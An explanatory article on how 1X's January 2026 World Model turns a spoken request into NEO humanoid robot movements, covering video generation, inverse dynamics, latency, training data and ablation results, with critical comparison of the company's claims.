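# How the 1X World Model turns a request into movements of the NEO robot

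## What is NEO, and what did 1X announce in January 2026?

NEO is a two-legged humanoid robot for household chores, made by the Norwegian-American robotics company 1X. In January 2026, 1X described a new system for controlling it, called the 1X World Model, or 1XWM. A person asks for a task in words. A video model then generates a short clip of NEO doing that task, starting from the robot's current camera image, and another model computes the movements that would reproduce the clip in the real room.

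Bernt Øivind Børnich founded 1X in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. Its first humanoid, EVE, moved on wheels and was built for logistics, security and healthcare. In 2022 the company renamed itself 1X and turned towards private homes, which led to NEO. The robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall (about 167 cm), weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and wears a washable knit suit over a body of soft polymer lattice. Its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write in *NEO Home Robot* that this design makes the robot's movements gentle and therefore safe around people. At launch each hand had 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. According to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, 1X has since designed a hand with 25, which will go on the first robots delivered to households.

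1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, with a $499 monthly subscription planned for later. Oitzman, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, wrote that the first year's production sold out within five days, and that 1X was using its production line in Hayward, California, to supply its own research and home-testing programmes. The company had promised deliveries in the United States during 2026. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026) still described NEO as "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, though Børnich had promised that robots would reach homes by the end of the year.

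According to 1X's *NEO* product page, early owners get "basic autonomy" and can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide the robot remotely through chores it cannot do. This remote control is known as teleoperation. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, published the week of the launch, Merritt (2025) explained that the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and has access to the robot's cameras. Merritt added that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

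Teleoperation also provides training data. While a person steers the robot, it can record its camera images and the movements the person chose, and engineers can use those recordings to train a model to make similar movements without an operator. Most AI for humanoid robots has depended on this kind of data. It is slow to gather because each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time, and a home contains far more objects and chores than any team of operators could work through.

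### The announcement of 12 January 2026

1X published a press release and a technical post about the new system on the same day, and they differ considerably in what they promise. In the press release, 1X (2026) said that NEO could now "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", even with unfamiliar objects and tasks, and Børnich called this the starting point of the robot's ability to teach itself nearly anything. In the technical post, 1X (2026) reported on eight tasks with thirty attempts at each, named pouring and drawing among the things that remain difficult, and argued that "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" would be enough to build on. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the system accepts any request that someone can put into words and generates a video in response. But NEO may not complete the task, and only the technical post gives figures on how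 often it does. The accounts are harder to reconcile on changing surroundings, since the press release describes NEO as "maintaining composure amid rapid environmental shifts", while the technical post lists tasks that call for quick reactions as an unsolved problem.

### What a robot policy does

The January 2026 version of 1XWM is what engineers call a policy, a program that decides what a robot does next. A policy takes in a person's request and the robot's observations, usually camera images and the current positions of its joints, and outputs actions, which are commands to the joints. For example, given an image of a kitchen counter and the words "grab the mug", a policy for NEO has to produce arm and finger movements that end with the mug in the robot's hand.

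A policy works for a particular embodiment, the robotics term for a body, including its shape, joints, cameras and limits. The commands that bring EVE's gripper to a mug would not work on NEO, which has legs, different arms and fingers. How much a robot can learn from recordings of others also depends on its embodiment. 1X built NEO with humanlike proportions and limbs that give when they touch something, as a person's do, and argues that this makes videos of human hands at work examples of movements NEO could make. A robot arm with a two-finger claw could learn less from the same footage.

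A closed-loop policy uses new camera images to correct the robot's movement as it happens. An open-loop policy fixes the whole movement in advance, so if someone nudges a mug a few centimetres to the left while NEO is reaching for it, the hand closes where the mug used to be. The January version of 1XWM plans about five seconds of movement from one starting image, and NEO then carries out that plan unchanged. 1X expects longer tasks to require closed-loop replanning, with some memory of what has already happened.

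### Why 1X turned to video

Many of the best-known robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To build one, engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the internet and can answer questions about a picture. They add a part that outputs robot actions, then train the result on robot recordings. 1X lists Physical Intelligence's π0.6, Figure's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 as examples. 1X has also taken a similar approach. On its product page, it describes Redwood AI, the model NEO uses to learn and repeat chores, as a vision-language model.

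1X's objection to VLAs concerns what the underlying model learns before it is trained on robot data. Vision-language training teaches a model to recognise and describe what is in an image. The model can correctly report that a mug full of coffee is next to the kettle without ever having had to predict what the coffee will do if a hand jerks the mug sideways. Robot recordings then have to supply the missing knowledge of how things move. 1X says this takes tens of thousands of hours of costly data for tasks that people find simple, and points out that some models, such as MolmoAct and Gemini Robotics 1.5, use additional training objectives to improve spatial reasoning.

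A generative video model, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, instead learns to produce new footage from a written description and, often, a starting image. To produce a believable clip of someone lifting a full mug, it must have learned something about how the arm bends, where the fingers close and how the liquid moves. It can learn this from the enormous amount of footage on the internet. 1X proposes to build on what such a model has learned and use robot data mainly to adapt it to NEO.

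Eric Jang, who joined 1X in 2022 and announced his departure shortly after the January release, has given a similar reason for choosing video models. From 2018 to 2021 he worked on BC-Z, which bet that supervised learning could absorb large amounts of robot data and pioneered several standard ingredients of today's VLAs. Video models were the next bet. He thinks the data they learn from is not very different from what a robot needs to learn, and that they handle unfamiliar situations better than one would expect. Jang helped make the decision, and his reasoning explains it but doesn't show that it succeeded.

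The technical post does not settle the matter either, because 1X did not test 1XWM against a VLA on the same tasks and published comparisons only between versions of its own system. 1X also cites no source for the figure of tens of thousands of hours. It acknowledges that video has a limitation too. A clip of a hand picking up a mug shows what happened, but not the commands that would make a robot's joints do the same. A VLA outputs such commands directly, whereas a policy built on video generation has to recover them from the video, so 1XWM needs an additional model, called an inverse dynamics model.

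### Earlier systems with the same name

The name "1X World Model" can be confusing because 1X had already used it for two systems with a different purpose. In machine learning, a world model is a program that predicts how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. 1X built its first one in 2024 for testing.

Household robots are hard to test. If a robot can do a thousand tasks, a new policy may improve some and worsen others, and nobody will know which without trying them all. A policy can also get worse when its software hasn't changed. 1X described a T-shirt-folding policy that deteriorated over 50 days, and noted that small changes in lighting or background can be enough to degrade performance. Conventional simulators offer repeatable conditions, but somebody has to build each object by hand, and most simulators handle rigid objects best, which makes laundry and curtains difficult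 to simulate. 1X instead trained a model on thousands of hours of recordings from EVE in homes and offices. Given a few camera frames and a proposed series of actions, the model generated video of what would happen next. It sometimes made basic mistakes. Objects changed colour or vanished, and in one clip a plate hung in the air after the gripper had let go.

In June 2025 1X (2025) presented a version of its world model that also covered NEO. The company hoped to reduce testing on real robots. According to the accompanying technical report, fully evaluating one policy across varied homes takes days to weeks, and reliable figures require hundreds to thousands of attempts. A single round of training can generate dozens of candidate policies, so 1X could test only a few of them on real robots. The 2025 model takes the opening frames and an exact sequence of actions and predicts a four-second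 clip. It also predicts a value for how well the task is going, which it learned from recordings that 1X had labelled as successes or failures.

In one task, EVE had to move an object from one section of a shelf to another. The world model correctly predicted success or failure in 63% of the attempts that 1X had kept out of training, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding recordings of a different task to the training data raised this to 71%. That may be accurate enough for choosing between policies, because errors on single attempts partly cancel out over many attempts. 1X calculated that if one policy really succeeds 15 percentage points more often than another, a world model that is right 70% of the time will pick the better policy in nine cases out of ten.

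In one demonstration, 1X gave the 2025 model the same starting image with four different action sequences. The model generated videos of NEO picking up a mug, wiping the countertop, stepping backwards and playing an imaginary guitar. In another comparison, the real scene contained a mug that the model had no information about, and its video showed the gripper following the commanded path and closing on empty space. This is the right result for a simulator. A model that added a mug because the movement looked like a grasp would give high scores to policies that miss.

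1X wrote at the time that, for the same reason, a world model for testing policies must follow exact robot trajectories, and that a phrase like "Grab the mug" is too imprecise to control it. The January 2026 version takes such a phrase as its input.

| | June 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Camera frames and an exact sequence of movements towards the mug | One camera frame and the words "grab the mug" |
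| What the video model produces | A clip of what those movements would lead to, and an estimate of success | A clip of NEO grabbing the mug |
| Where the movements come from | The policy under test supplies them beforehand | The inverse dynamics model infers them from the clip |
| What happens next | Engineers compare the result with those of other policies, and no robot has to move | NEO carries out the movements |

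The January system therefore reverses the order of the earlier ones, in which the movements came first and the video showed their consequences. The video now comes first, and the movements have to fit it. 1X does not explain in the technical post whether the new model was developed from the 2025 one or shares only its name.

The reversal also makes a mistake more serious. If the 2025 model wrongly showed NEO getting hold of the mug, engineers got a score that was too high, which they could check later on a real robot. NEO acts on what the January model predicts, so the same error may cause the hand to come down beside the mug or knock it over.

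## What happens between a request and NEO's movement?

Suppose NEO is standing at a kitchen counter in front of an orange and an open lunch box, and someone asks it to put the orange in the box. 1X's press release lists packing a lunch box as one of its demonstrations. RoboHorizon's *1X's NEO Robot Learns by Watching Videos, Not Tedious Training* (2026), a blog article about the release, gives the prompt as "pack this orange into the lunchbox". The table shows how the system handles that request, step by step.

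| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Spoken or typed words | A text prompt | Not given |
| Starting frame | NEO's view of the counter | One camera image | Not given |
| Transfer to the server | The prompt and the image | The same, ready for the video model | Not given |
| Video generation | The prompt and the image | A clip of NEO putting the orange in the box | 11 seconds |
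| Extraction of actions | The clip | A timed series of movements for NEO | 1 second |
| Execution | The movements | The orange in the box, if all goes well | About 5 seconds, the length of the clip |

### The words and the picture

The video model works from text, so a spoken request has to become text first. 1X does not describe how this happens in the January system. *Redwood AI* (2025) describes the equivalent step for Redwood, 1X's earlier model for NEO. A language model running outside the robot infers the person's goal from the conversation, and a sentence encoder converts that goal into a list of numbers, which Redwood takes as input. 1X has not said whether 1XWM uses any of the same software.

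It is also unclear whether the video model receives the person's own words or a longer version. 1X trained the model on detailed descriptions of what happens in each video, because it found that short captions gave worse results. But someone in a kitchen will say "put the orange in the lunch box" without specifying which hand should reach for it or from which side. A language model could expand the request first, but 1X doesn't mention such a step.

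The starting frame is the only information about the room that 1X lists as an input to the video model. It shows which orange "this orange" refers to, where the lunch box is and where NEO's hands are. If the lunch box is in a cupboard behind the robot, the frame doesn't show it, and any box in the generated clip will be made up. The model also has to estimate the distance to the orange from this single image. NEO can estimate depth by comparing images from two cameras, which 1X has used to help it climb stairs, but 1X lists depth and stereo vision as future work for 1XWM.

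An orange on a counter suits these limits well. Most of the robot recordings that 1X used in the last stage of training show NEO picking up and putting down objects on tabletops, with its hands in view. The technical post doesn't describe how NEO would get to the counter. Redwood controls walking and arm movements together, so the robot can position itself for a grasp.

The prompt then goes from the user's interface to a model inference server, a computer that runs the trained model. The image must get there too, because the video starts from it. Generating the video takes several GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and 1X set up this part with the cloud-computing company Verda. The video model has 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Redwood has 160 million and runs entirely on the robot.

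In 2025 1X said one of Redwood's strengths was that it let NEO work in basements, gardens and homes with poor internet. 1XWM needs a connection, at least until the server has finished its part. 1X does not specify where the server is or what NEO does if the connection fails. It also does not explain how Redwood shares the work with 1XWM, which its research page describes as NEO's "cognitive core".

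### From the clip to the arm

The video model is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many passes, guided by the prompt and the starting frame, until a clear video is left. The model generates this video before the robot moves. The clip opens on the counter as NEO's camera recorded it, then shows NEO's hand reaching out, closing around the orange, carrying it to the box and letting go.

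The inverse dynamics model, or IDM, then estimates the movements by comparing frames of the clip. 1X averages many overlapping estimates to make the motion smooth. In the method 1X describes, the IDM receives the frames but not the request. If the video model generated a clip that didn't match the request, such as one of NEO lifting the lunch box, the IDM would still convert it into movements, and NEO would lift the lunch box.

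1X describes one check, which uses measurements from the IDM to reject generated videos whose movements NEO's body could not make. The company gives no threshold for rejection, and it is hard to tell how much the check mattered in practice, because all but one of the experiments 1X reports used a single generated video per attempt. Replacing a rejected video would take another 11 seconds, unless the server had generated several at once on additional hardware.

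NEO then carries out the movements. 1X writes that it executes them "directly on the robot", which leaves out a good deal of engineering. A list of arm positions does not specify how hard each motor should pull, and a two-legged robot holding out an orange has to shift its weight to avoid tipping over. In a post about Redwood, 1X described a separate controller that receives a series of target body poses and works out how to follow them while keeping the robot balanced. 1X trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program gets a higher score for better results. Both Redwood and human operators could steer NEO through this controller. 1X does not mention balance or motor control in the January post, so it is not known whether 1XWM uses the same controller.

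### Twelve seconds of waiting for five seconds of movement

1X reports that the video model takes 11 seconds to generate 5 seconds of video, and the IDM takes 1 more second to extract the actions. NEO therefore starts to move about 12 seconds after the person asks for the orange, and finishes after about 17 seconds. The real wait is probably a little longer, because 1X gives no figures for converting speech into text or for sending data to and from the server.

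A 12-second wait may be tolerable for a single short task, but most chores take longer than one five-second clip, so the delay could recur. If NEO did a 20-second chore as four successive clips, taking a new starting image before each one, it would need 4 × (12 + 5) = 68 seconds and would spend 48 of them waiting. 1X did not report chaining clips this way, so these figures are only arithmetic based on its timings.

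The server could save time by preparing the next clip while NEO is still carrying out the current one. With the January timings, the same imaginary chore would then take 4 × 12 + 5 = 53 seconds. But the server would have to begin each new clip before NEO had finished the last one, so it would have to start from the final frame of its own generated video instead of a photograph of the finished movement. If that frame showed the orange in NEO's hand when the orange had really rolled off the counter, the next clip would begin with the same mistake. NEO would also still pause between clips unless the server could finish each five-second clip in five seconds or less, which is at least 2.4 times as fast as in January.

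### Acting on an old picture

When NEO starts to move, its picture of the kitchen is 12 seconds old. The system runs open loop, so NEO does not update that picture as it moves, and by the time NEO finishes, the picture is 17 seconds old. If someone slides the lunch box along the counter while the server is working, the clip will still show the box in its old place, and NEO will let go of the orange there. If someone puts a cup down between the orange and the box, the arm's planned path may run through the cup.

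NEO's own mistakes have the same effect. If the orange slips out of its fingers after two seconds, the empty hand still moves to the box and opens. The process 1X describes has no step that compares the generated video with what is happening on the counter, so the system cannot detect when they differ.

A balance controller like the one 1X built for Redwood would help with only part of this. It receives information about the robot's own body, so if someone bumped into NEO, it could keep the robot upright and close to the planned movement. But it would have no information about where the orange was, so if the orange moved, the hand would miss it even while following the planned path perfectly.

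Redwood, by contrast, runs at about five cycles per second, so it computes new commands around 25 times in the five seconds that 1XWM plans all at once. If the lunch box moves, Redwood can receive an image of it in the new position a fraction of a second later, which gives it a chance to correct the movement. That does not guarantee a correct response, and 1X has not published a comparison of the two models on the same task.

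The delay matters little if NEO is reaching for an orange in an otherwise empty kitchen, because the orange will stay where it is for 17 seconds. It matters more around a toddler, a dog or a person reaching out to take something from NEO's hand, since none of them will stay still that long. 1X accepts that reactive tasks need faster inference, meaning that the models must produce their output in less time. It says the same of contact-rich manipulation, in which the robot presses or rubs against something and small differences in position can change the result. RoboHorizon goes further and calls the delay "a non-starter" for such tasks. At the January speeds, that is fair for any task that requires a response to a sudden change.

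The timings also suggest a more modest reading of 1X's press release, which promised composure amid rapid changes. The company was writing about the lighting, clutter and general disorder of homes. Each request begins with a new image, so 1XWM can account for a kitchen that is darker or messier than it was an hour ago. It has no comparable way to handle changes that happen after NEO takes the image.

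### What 1X proposes

1X names faster inference and closed-loop replanning with memory as remedies. Faster inference alone would shorten the wait and give NEO a more recent image to work from. But even if the server produced a clip instantly, NEO would still spend five seconds carrying out a plan based on one image.

Replanning addresses that problem. NEO would take another image, generate a new video from it and continue with a new plan. 1X expects this to help with drift, the gradual build-up of small errors, and with recovery when something goes wrong. An orange on the floor would appear in the next image, and the next clip could show NEO bending down to pick it up. However, 1X discusses replanning for tasks longer than five seconds and does not say how often NEO would do it. If NEO replanned only between clips, it still could not correct a movement halfway through. Some other video-based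 systems already use new camera images while the robot is moving.

Memory is necessary because a single image often leaves out information the robot needs. Suppose the request was to pack the orange and then close the lid. Once the lid is shut, a new photograph shows a closed lunch box and no orange. With only this photograph and the original request, a model could not determine whether the orange was inside or the robot still had to look for one. 1X calls this problem partial observability.

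1X's later posts on the subject give no newer timings. *Developing NEO’s AI Using NVIDIA’s Robotics Platform* (1X, 2026), published in March, explains that a Jetson Thor computer inside NEO runs large models locally, which helps the robot respond quickly and rely less on external computers. It does not say whether 1XWM is one of those models. In June, 1X (2026) announced a World Model Lab that will train video models from scratch on data the company considers useful for robots, but the announcement does not discuss how fast the models run. The 12-second delay was measured in January 2026, and the system 1X uses now may be faster.

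## How do internet video, human video and robot data fit together?

The video model went through three stages of training before it could generate a clip of NEO packing an orange. It learned first from internet video, then from video that people filmed from their own point of view while doing tasks, and finally from recordings of NEO. 1X gives the following quantities.

| Stage | Training data | Amount | Purpose |
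|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Internet video | "Web-scale", with no figure | To learn how people and objects move, and which words describe those movements |
| Mid-training | Egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task | 900 hours | To learn what handling objects looks like in the first person |
| Fine-tuning | Recordings of NEO | 70 hours | To learn what NEO looks like and how its body moves |

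The inverse dynamics model (IDM) learned separately, from 400 hours of robot recordings.

Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, and the most recent training most directly affects how the clips look. If 1X had trained on human video last, the model would probably generate human hands where NEO's should be. However, a model can lose some of what it learned from the internet as it adapts to one robot. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. (The first author is Joel Jang, not Eric Jang of 1X.) 1X names *DreamGen* as one of the works its method follows, but does not say whether it also used low-rank adaptation.

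### Learning from internet video

1X does not say which model its 14-billion-parameter backbone is based on, or who trained that original model. The openly available Wan family of video models includes one of the same size, and Jang and colleagues used Wan for most of their robot experiments, but neither fact shows that 1X used it.

Without the base model's name, outsiders cannot look up what its original training footage contained. This affects how to read 1X's results, because the company calls a task "out of distribution" when it is unlike the NEO recordings. Ironing a shirt would qualify if it were missing from those recordings, even though the internet footage used to train the model probably included many examples of it.

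1X has not published its training objective either. Models of this kind usually learn by an exercise in which engineers mix a real clip with random noise and the model has to estimate how to get from the noise back to the clip. *Wan* (2025) sets out a common version, known as flow matching. A separate program first compresses the clip into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent. The training software then mixes the latent with noise:

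$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

For a model that receives both a text and a first frame, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert u_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, c,\, f) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_1$ is the latent of the real clip.
- $x_0$ is random noise of the same size, drawn from a standard normal distribution.
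- $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 there is only noise, and at 1 there is only the clip.
- $x_t$ is the mixture that the model receives.
- $c$ is the caption and $f$ is the first frame, both encoded as numbers.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $u_\theta$ is the model's output, an estimate of the change that leads from the noise to the clip.
- $x_1 - x_0$ is the correct answer.
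- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ means that the software squares the error in each entry of the latent and adds up the results.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of $t$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the average error that training reduces.

Suppose one entry of the latent is 0.8 in the real clip and −0.4 in the noise. At $t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the model outputs 1.0, its squared error for this entry is 0.04, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

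*Hierarchical Diffusion for Camera-controlled Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) gives the same objective for Wan's 14-billion-parameter image-to-video model, using a single symbol for everything that guides the generation. To supply the first frame, *Wan* places the image before a series of blank frames and adds a mask that marks which frames to keep and which to generate. When the model generates a new clip, it has no $x_1$, so it follows its own estimates from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. This typically takes Wan around 50 steps, which is one reason video generation is slow.

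The formula doesn't include motor commands, so a video of a person washing dishes is as usable as a recording of NEO. All three stages can use the same exercise, with only the clips and captions changing.

### Why a general video model is not enough

A model trained on internet video can generate convincing footage of someone packing a lunch box. 1X argues that such a model usually fails in at least one of three ways when a robot has to follow the footage.

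The generated clip has to look as if NEO's own camera recorded it, with the same lens and from the same height, and it has to show distances accurately. If the counter in the clip is slightly deeper than the real one, the hand will reach too far. The robot in the clip must also move only in ways that NEO can, without bending an elbow past its limit or swinging an arm faster than the motors allow. The clip has to obey physics too. If an orange jumps from the counter into the box by itself, the task looks finished, but the clip shows no movement that NEO could copy to get the same result.

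NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes such failures in a single attempt with Google's Veo 3.1, using an unrefined prompt. The model was given a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked to show the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth, the background stayed stable and the two actions came in the right order. But the robot's two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, the arm almost immediately became a different robot with fewer joints, and the lever did not go all the way down. An IDM trained on the original arm would have had little usable information, because that arm was no longer in the video.

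Jang and colleagues measured the problem more systematically with four video models. They gave each model starting images of a humanoid called GR1 and instructions for behaviours missing from the robot training data. GPT-4o then judged whether the generated clips followed the instructions. Before fine-tuning, three of the models scored 0% and Nvidia's Cosmos scored 6%. After fine-tuning on GR1 recordings, the four scored between 38% and 72%.

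### What 900 hours of human video add

Internet video contains much more third-person footage, which can show a person's whole body, than first-person (egocentric) footage. NEO's camera gives a first-person view, in which the robot's forearms reach into the picture and often hide the object they are about to touch. *EgoExo-WM* (Tran, Martín-Martín and Grauman, 2026) describes egocentric video as scarce enough to limit models that predict the world from a first-person view, and proposes converting abundant third-person video into egocentric video. 1X instead added a training stage with 900 hours of real egocentric footage, without naming the datasets.

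According to 1X, the model can generate video of general manipulation after this stage but still struggles to show NEO doing it. It has learned what tasks look like from a first-person view, but only with human hands.

Human video is attractive partly because it is quick to collect. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises results from EgoMimic, a 2025 study by Kareer and colleagues, in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour by doing a task themselves, compared with 135 an hour using a robot. A policy trained on two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data also scored 128 points, compared with 74 for one trained on three hours of robot data.

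In some settings, however, an hour of human video helps a model less than an hour of robot data. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model first trained on 1,000 hours of egocentric human video matched one trained on 100 hours of robot data, and slightly surpassed it on several groups of tasks. It therefore took about ten hours of human video to match one hour of robot data, but the experiment used a vision-language model, and the ratio may differ for a video model like 1X's.

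*HumanScale* (2026), which uses a video-based policy, offers a reason for combining human video with robot data. Human video covers many more scenes, objects and tasks than robot operators can record. Its main weakness is that it shows a human body instead of the robot's, which a smaller amount of robot data can correct for afterwards. 1X's last two training stages use the two kinds of data in the same way, with about 13 hours of human video for every hour of NEO data.

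### The case for a humanlike body

1X argues that NEO's shape makes this correction easier. A video model trained on thousands of clips of people ironing can generate a clip of NEO moving an iron as a person would. To copy the movement, NEO needs arms and hands with proportions and a range of motion similar to a person's. The iron also has to respond to NEO as it would to a person, which depends on friction, inertia and how far the arm gives when it meets resistance. 1X says NEO matches people closely in both respects and concludes, "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do."

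1X reports that NEO managed tasks that needed two hands or involved another person, although its robot training data contained neither. The company reasonably concludes that this knowledge came from internet and egocentric video. The result is weaker evidence about the role of NEO's body, because 1X did not try the same video model on a robot of another shape.

Other research suggests that a humanlike body is not essential. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents VERA, which also combines a 14-billion-parameter video model with an IDM. VERA controlled a Panda, a single robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, in a setting absent from its training data. But the video model had first trained on 39,816 recordings of that type of arm, so a humanlike body might still reduce the amount of robot data needed. Testing this would require comparing two robots of different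 shapes with equal amounts of training data.

Humans and robots with similar proportions may still differ in ways that matter. *EgoStudy* (2026) cites research showing that differences between human and robot movement can limit transfer even when human hands are tracked accurately. It also cites a comparison called EgoWAM, in which human video helped more on two-handed tasks when the model predicted visual features or three-dimensional motion than when it predicted pixels. 1XWM has to produce video frames because its IDM works from them, so it may not get as much out of human footage as it could.

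### Seventy hours of NEO, and another 400

The recordings in the last stage cover very little of what people do at home. NEO picks something up in 69.4% of the segments, puts something down in 29.3%, and does something else in 1.3%. (1X's caption gives 98.5% for picking and placing together, but the figures in the chart add up to 98.7%.) 1X does not list what the "other" category contains, but it would amount to about 55 minutes of the 70 hours if all the segments were equally long.

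These recordings, which 1X selected for quality, show the model NEO's fingers, how far its arms reach and what its camera images look like. They can hardly teach it how to iron a shirt or water a plant, so 1X relies on the earlier stages for that.

1X writes that 1XWM can handle new objects, motions and tasks without pretraining on large-scale robot data. This is accurate for the video model, but NEO cannot act on a video without the IDM, which needed 400 hours of robot recordings. 1X does not state whether those 400 hours include the 70 hours used to fine-tune the video model. The complete system used between 400 and 470 hours of robot data, about six times the amount used for fine-tuning.

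That is still far below the tens of thousands of hours that 1X says vision-language-action models need. The extra hours are also easier to collect, because the IDM only has to learn which commands go with which visible movements. Its data can include random motion and failed attempts, so nobody has to demonstrate a task correctly.

### Longer captions

The formula for training includes a caption, $c$, and many egocentric datasets have only a few words for each video. 1X therefore had a vision-language model watch the clips and write longer descriptions, a process known as caption upsampling. 1X does not print an example. An invented one might look like this:

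| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Wash plate." | "First-person view of a kitchen sink. The left hand holds a white plate by its rim, tilted towards the tap. The right hand picks up the green sponge to the right of the tap, presses it against the middle of the plate and moves it outwards in small circles. The camera stays still." |

Many videos fit the words "wash plate". The person could use either hand, a brush or a sponge, or hold the plate under running water. With only the short caption, the model cannot connect the circling movement to any words. The longer caption includes "presses" and "small circles", which may also appear in captions for wiping a table or polishing a shoe.

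*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) describes a similar process for robot training. Its captions need to specify how the hand or gripper does the task, which hand is active, which object it handles when several look alike, and how the camera moves. These details are meant to reduce the model's uncertainty about what happens next.

Another reason 1X gives is that video models are pretrained on detailed captions, so two-word captions in the later stages would be unlike any text the model had learned to follow. The company cites OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 as a precedent for descriptive captions. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) takes the idea further by using one detailed caption format for ordinary images, general video, egocentric video and robot recordings, with a few extra fields for all but the images.

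A vision-language model can misdescribe a clip, for example by confusing the left hand with the right, and 1X gives no error rate for its captions. One remedy for the short requests that people make is to rewrite them as much longer prompts, and *Wan* shows examples of user prompts next to their rewritten versions.

### Which videos people accepted

1X compared three versions of its model to test how much egocentric video and detailed captions mattered. Experiments like this, in which engineers leave out part of a system to see its effect, are called ablations.

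| Version | Egocentric video | Detailed captions |
|---|---|---|
| Full 1XWM | Yes | Yes |
| No egocentric video | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The experiment had no version with egocentric video and short captions. Isolating the effect of captions therefore requires comparing the two versions that skipped the egocentric stage, where the difference comes from the captions on the NEO recordings. 1X introduced longer captions to deal with the brief descriptions in egocentric datasets, but the experiment does not show how much they improved training on the 900 hours of egocentric video.

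For the first ablation, 1X assembled three sets of 500 starting images, each paired with a prompt. The three versions generated videos from them, and human annotators accepted or rejected each video based on whether it was physically plausible, whether NEO completed the task and whether the robot looked and moved like NEO. 1X shows the acceptance rates in a bar chart and describes only the direction of the changes in the text.

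| Test set | Contents | Effect of detailed captions | Effect of adding egocentric video |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Mostly picking and placing, with clutter and awkwardly positioned objects | Better | Neutral or negative |
| New tasks | Whisking in a bowl, pulling out a tissue, picking the bigger object, two-handed tasks and others, with simple backgrounds | Better | Better |
| Generated images | Picking up unfamiliar household objects in scenes made by an image generator | Better | Better |

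Detailed captions helped on all tasks, including those that NEO's own recordings cover best. Egocentric video helped on tasks that those recordings barely cover. This fits 1X's explanation that human footage gives the model general knowledge of manipulation that carries over to NEO.

With 500 videos per set, chance alone should typically move an acceptance rate by at most about 2.2 percentage points, the standard error given by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500). The judging is harder to assess because 1X does not say how many people reviewed each video, how often they agreed or whether they knew which version had produced it.

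The test sets also separate difficulties that would occur together in a home. The unfamiliar objects appeared only in picking tasks, and the new tasks took place against simple backgrounds, so no set included an unfamiliar action in a cluttered kitchen.

### Why human video may not help with familiar tasks

To explain the result on familiar tasks, 1X suggests that egocentric data may "dilute the post-training mix". NEO's recordings already show how it picks things up from a table, so footage of human hands adds little and may make the training data less relevant to NEO's own movements.

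This explanation does not quite fit 1X's description of training. If the egocentric stage ended before the NEO stage began, the final stage contained no human video to dilute the robot data. 1X may have kept some human footage in the last stage, or it may use "post-training" for everything after internet pretraining, but it does not specify. Alternatively, 70 hours of fine-tuning may not have fully replaced what the model learned from 900 hours of egocentric human video.

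*HubEgo-100K* reports a similar effect in DexWild, a 2025 study by Tao and colleagues. With human data added, robots succeeded nearly four times as often in unfamiliar environments as with robot data alone, but performance fell when the proportion of human data was too high. 1X compared only 900 hours of human data with none, so its results do not show whether 200 hours would have kept the benefit for new tasks without the possible drop in performance on familiar ones.

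### What happened on the robot

In the second ablation, NEO used each of the three versions to attempt six tasks: steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. Each version had 30 attempts per task, for 540 attempts in all. 1X used the same robot and setting throughout, and NEO carried out whatever video the model produced, without anyone filtering out bad ones.

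Grabbing chips was the only task that resembled the NEO recordings, and all three versions did about equally well at it. The annotators had found that detailed captions helped even on familiar tasks, so the two experiments' results differ slightly. Thirty attempts may be too few to reveal a small improvement, since at a success rate of 50% the standard error is about 9 percentage points for one version and about 13 for the difference between two. Better-looking videos may also make no difference once a clip is good enough for a simple grasp.

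The versions differed most clearly at scrubbing a dish. 1X reports that the two reduced versions misinterpreted the instruction and never succeeded, while the full model succeeded at least some of the time. Egocentric footage might correct this kind of mistake, since people filming their own housework often wash dishes. Better captions on that footage could also help by linking the word "scrub" to a particular movement. 1X did not test a version with egocentric video and short captions, which might have distinguished between the two explanations.

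A model that fails all 30 attempts could still succeed occasionally. With a true success rate of 5%, it would fail 30 times in a row with probability 0.95³⁰, about 21%. With a true rate of 10%, that probability falls to about 4%. The reduced versions were therefore probably very poor at scrubbing dishes, but the full model's advantage over them also depends on its own success rate, which 1X also measured over 30 attempts.

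1X acknowledges that the evaluation was not blind, so the people running it could know which version they were testing. That matters little when NEO misses the dish completely, but more when someone has to decide whether an ironed or steamed shirt is flat enough to count as a success. The company also did not control for checkpoint selection. Checkpoints are copies that engineers save as a model changes during training, and one version may have done better partly because 1X happened to test a good checkpoint.

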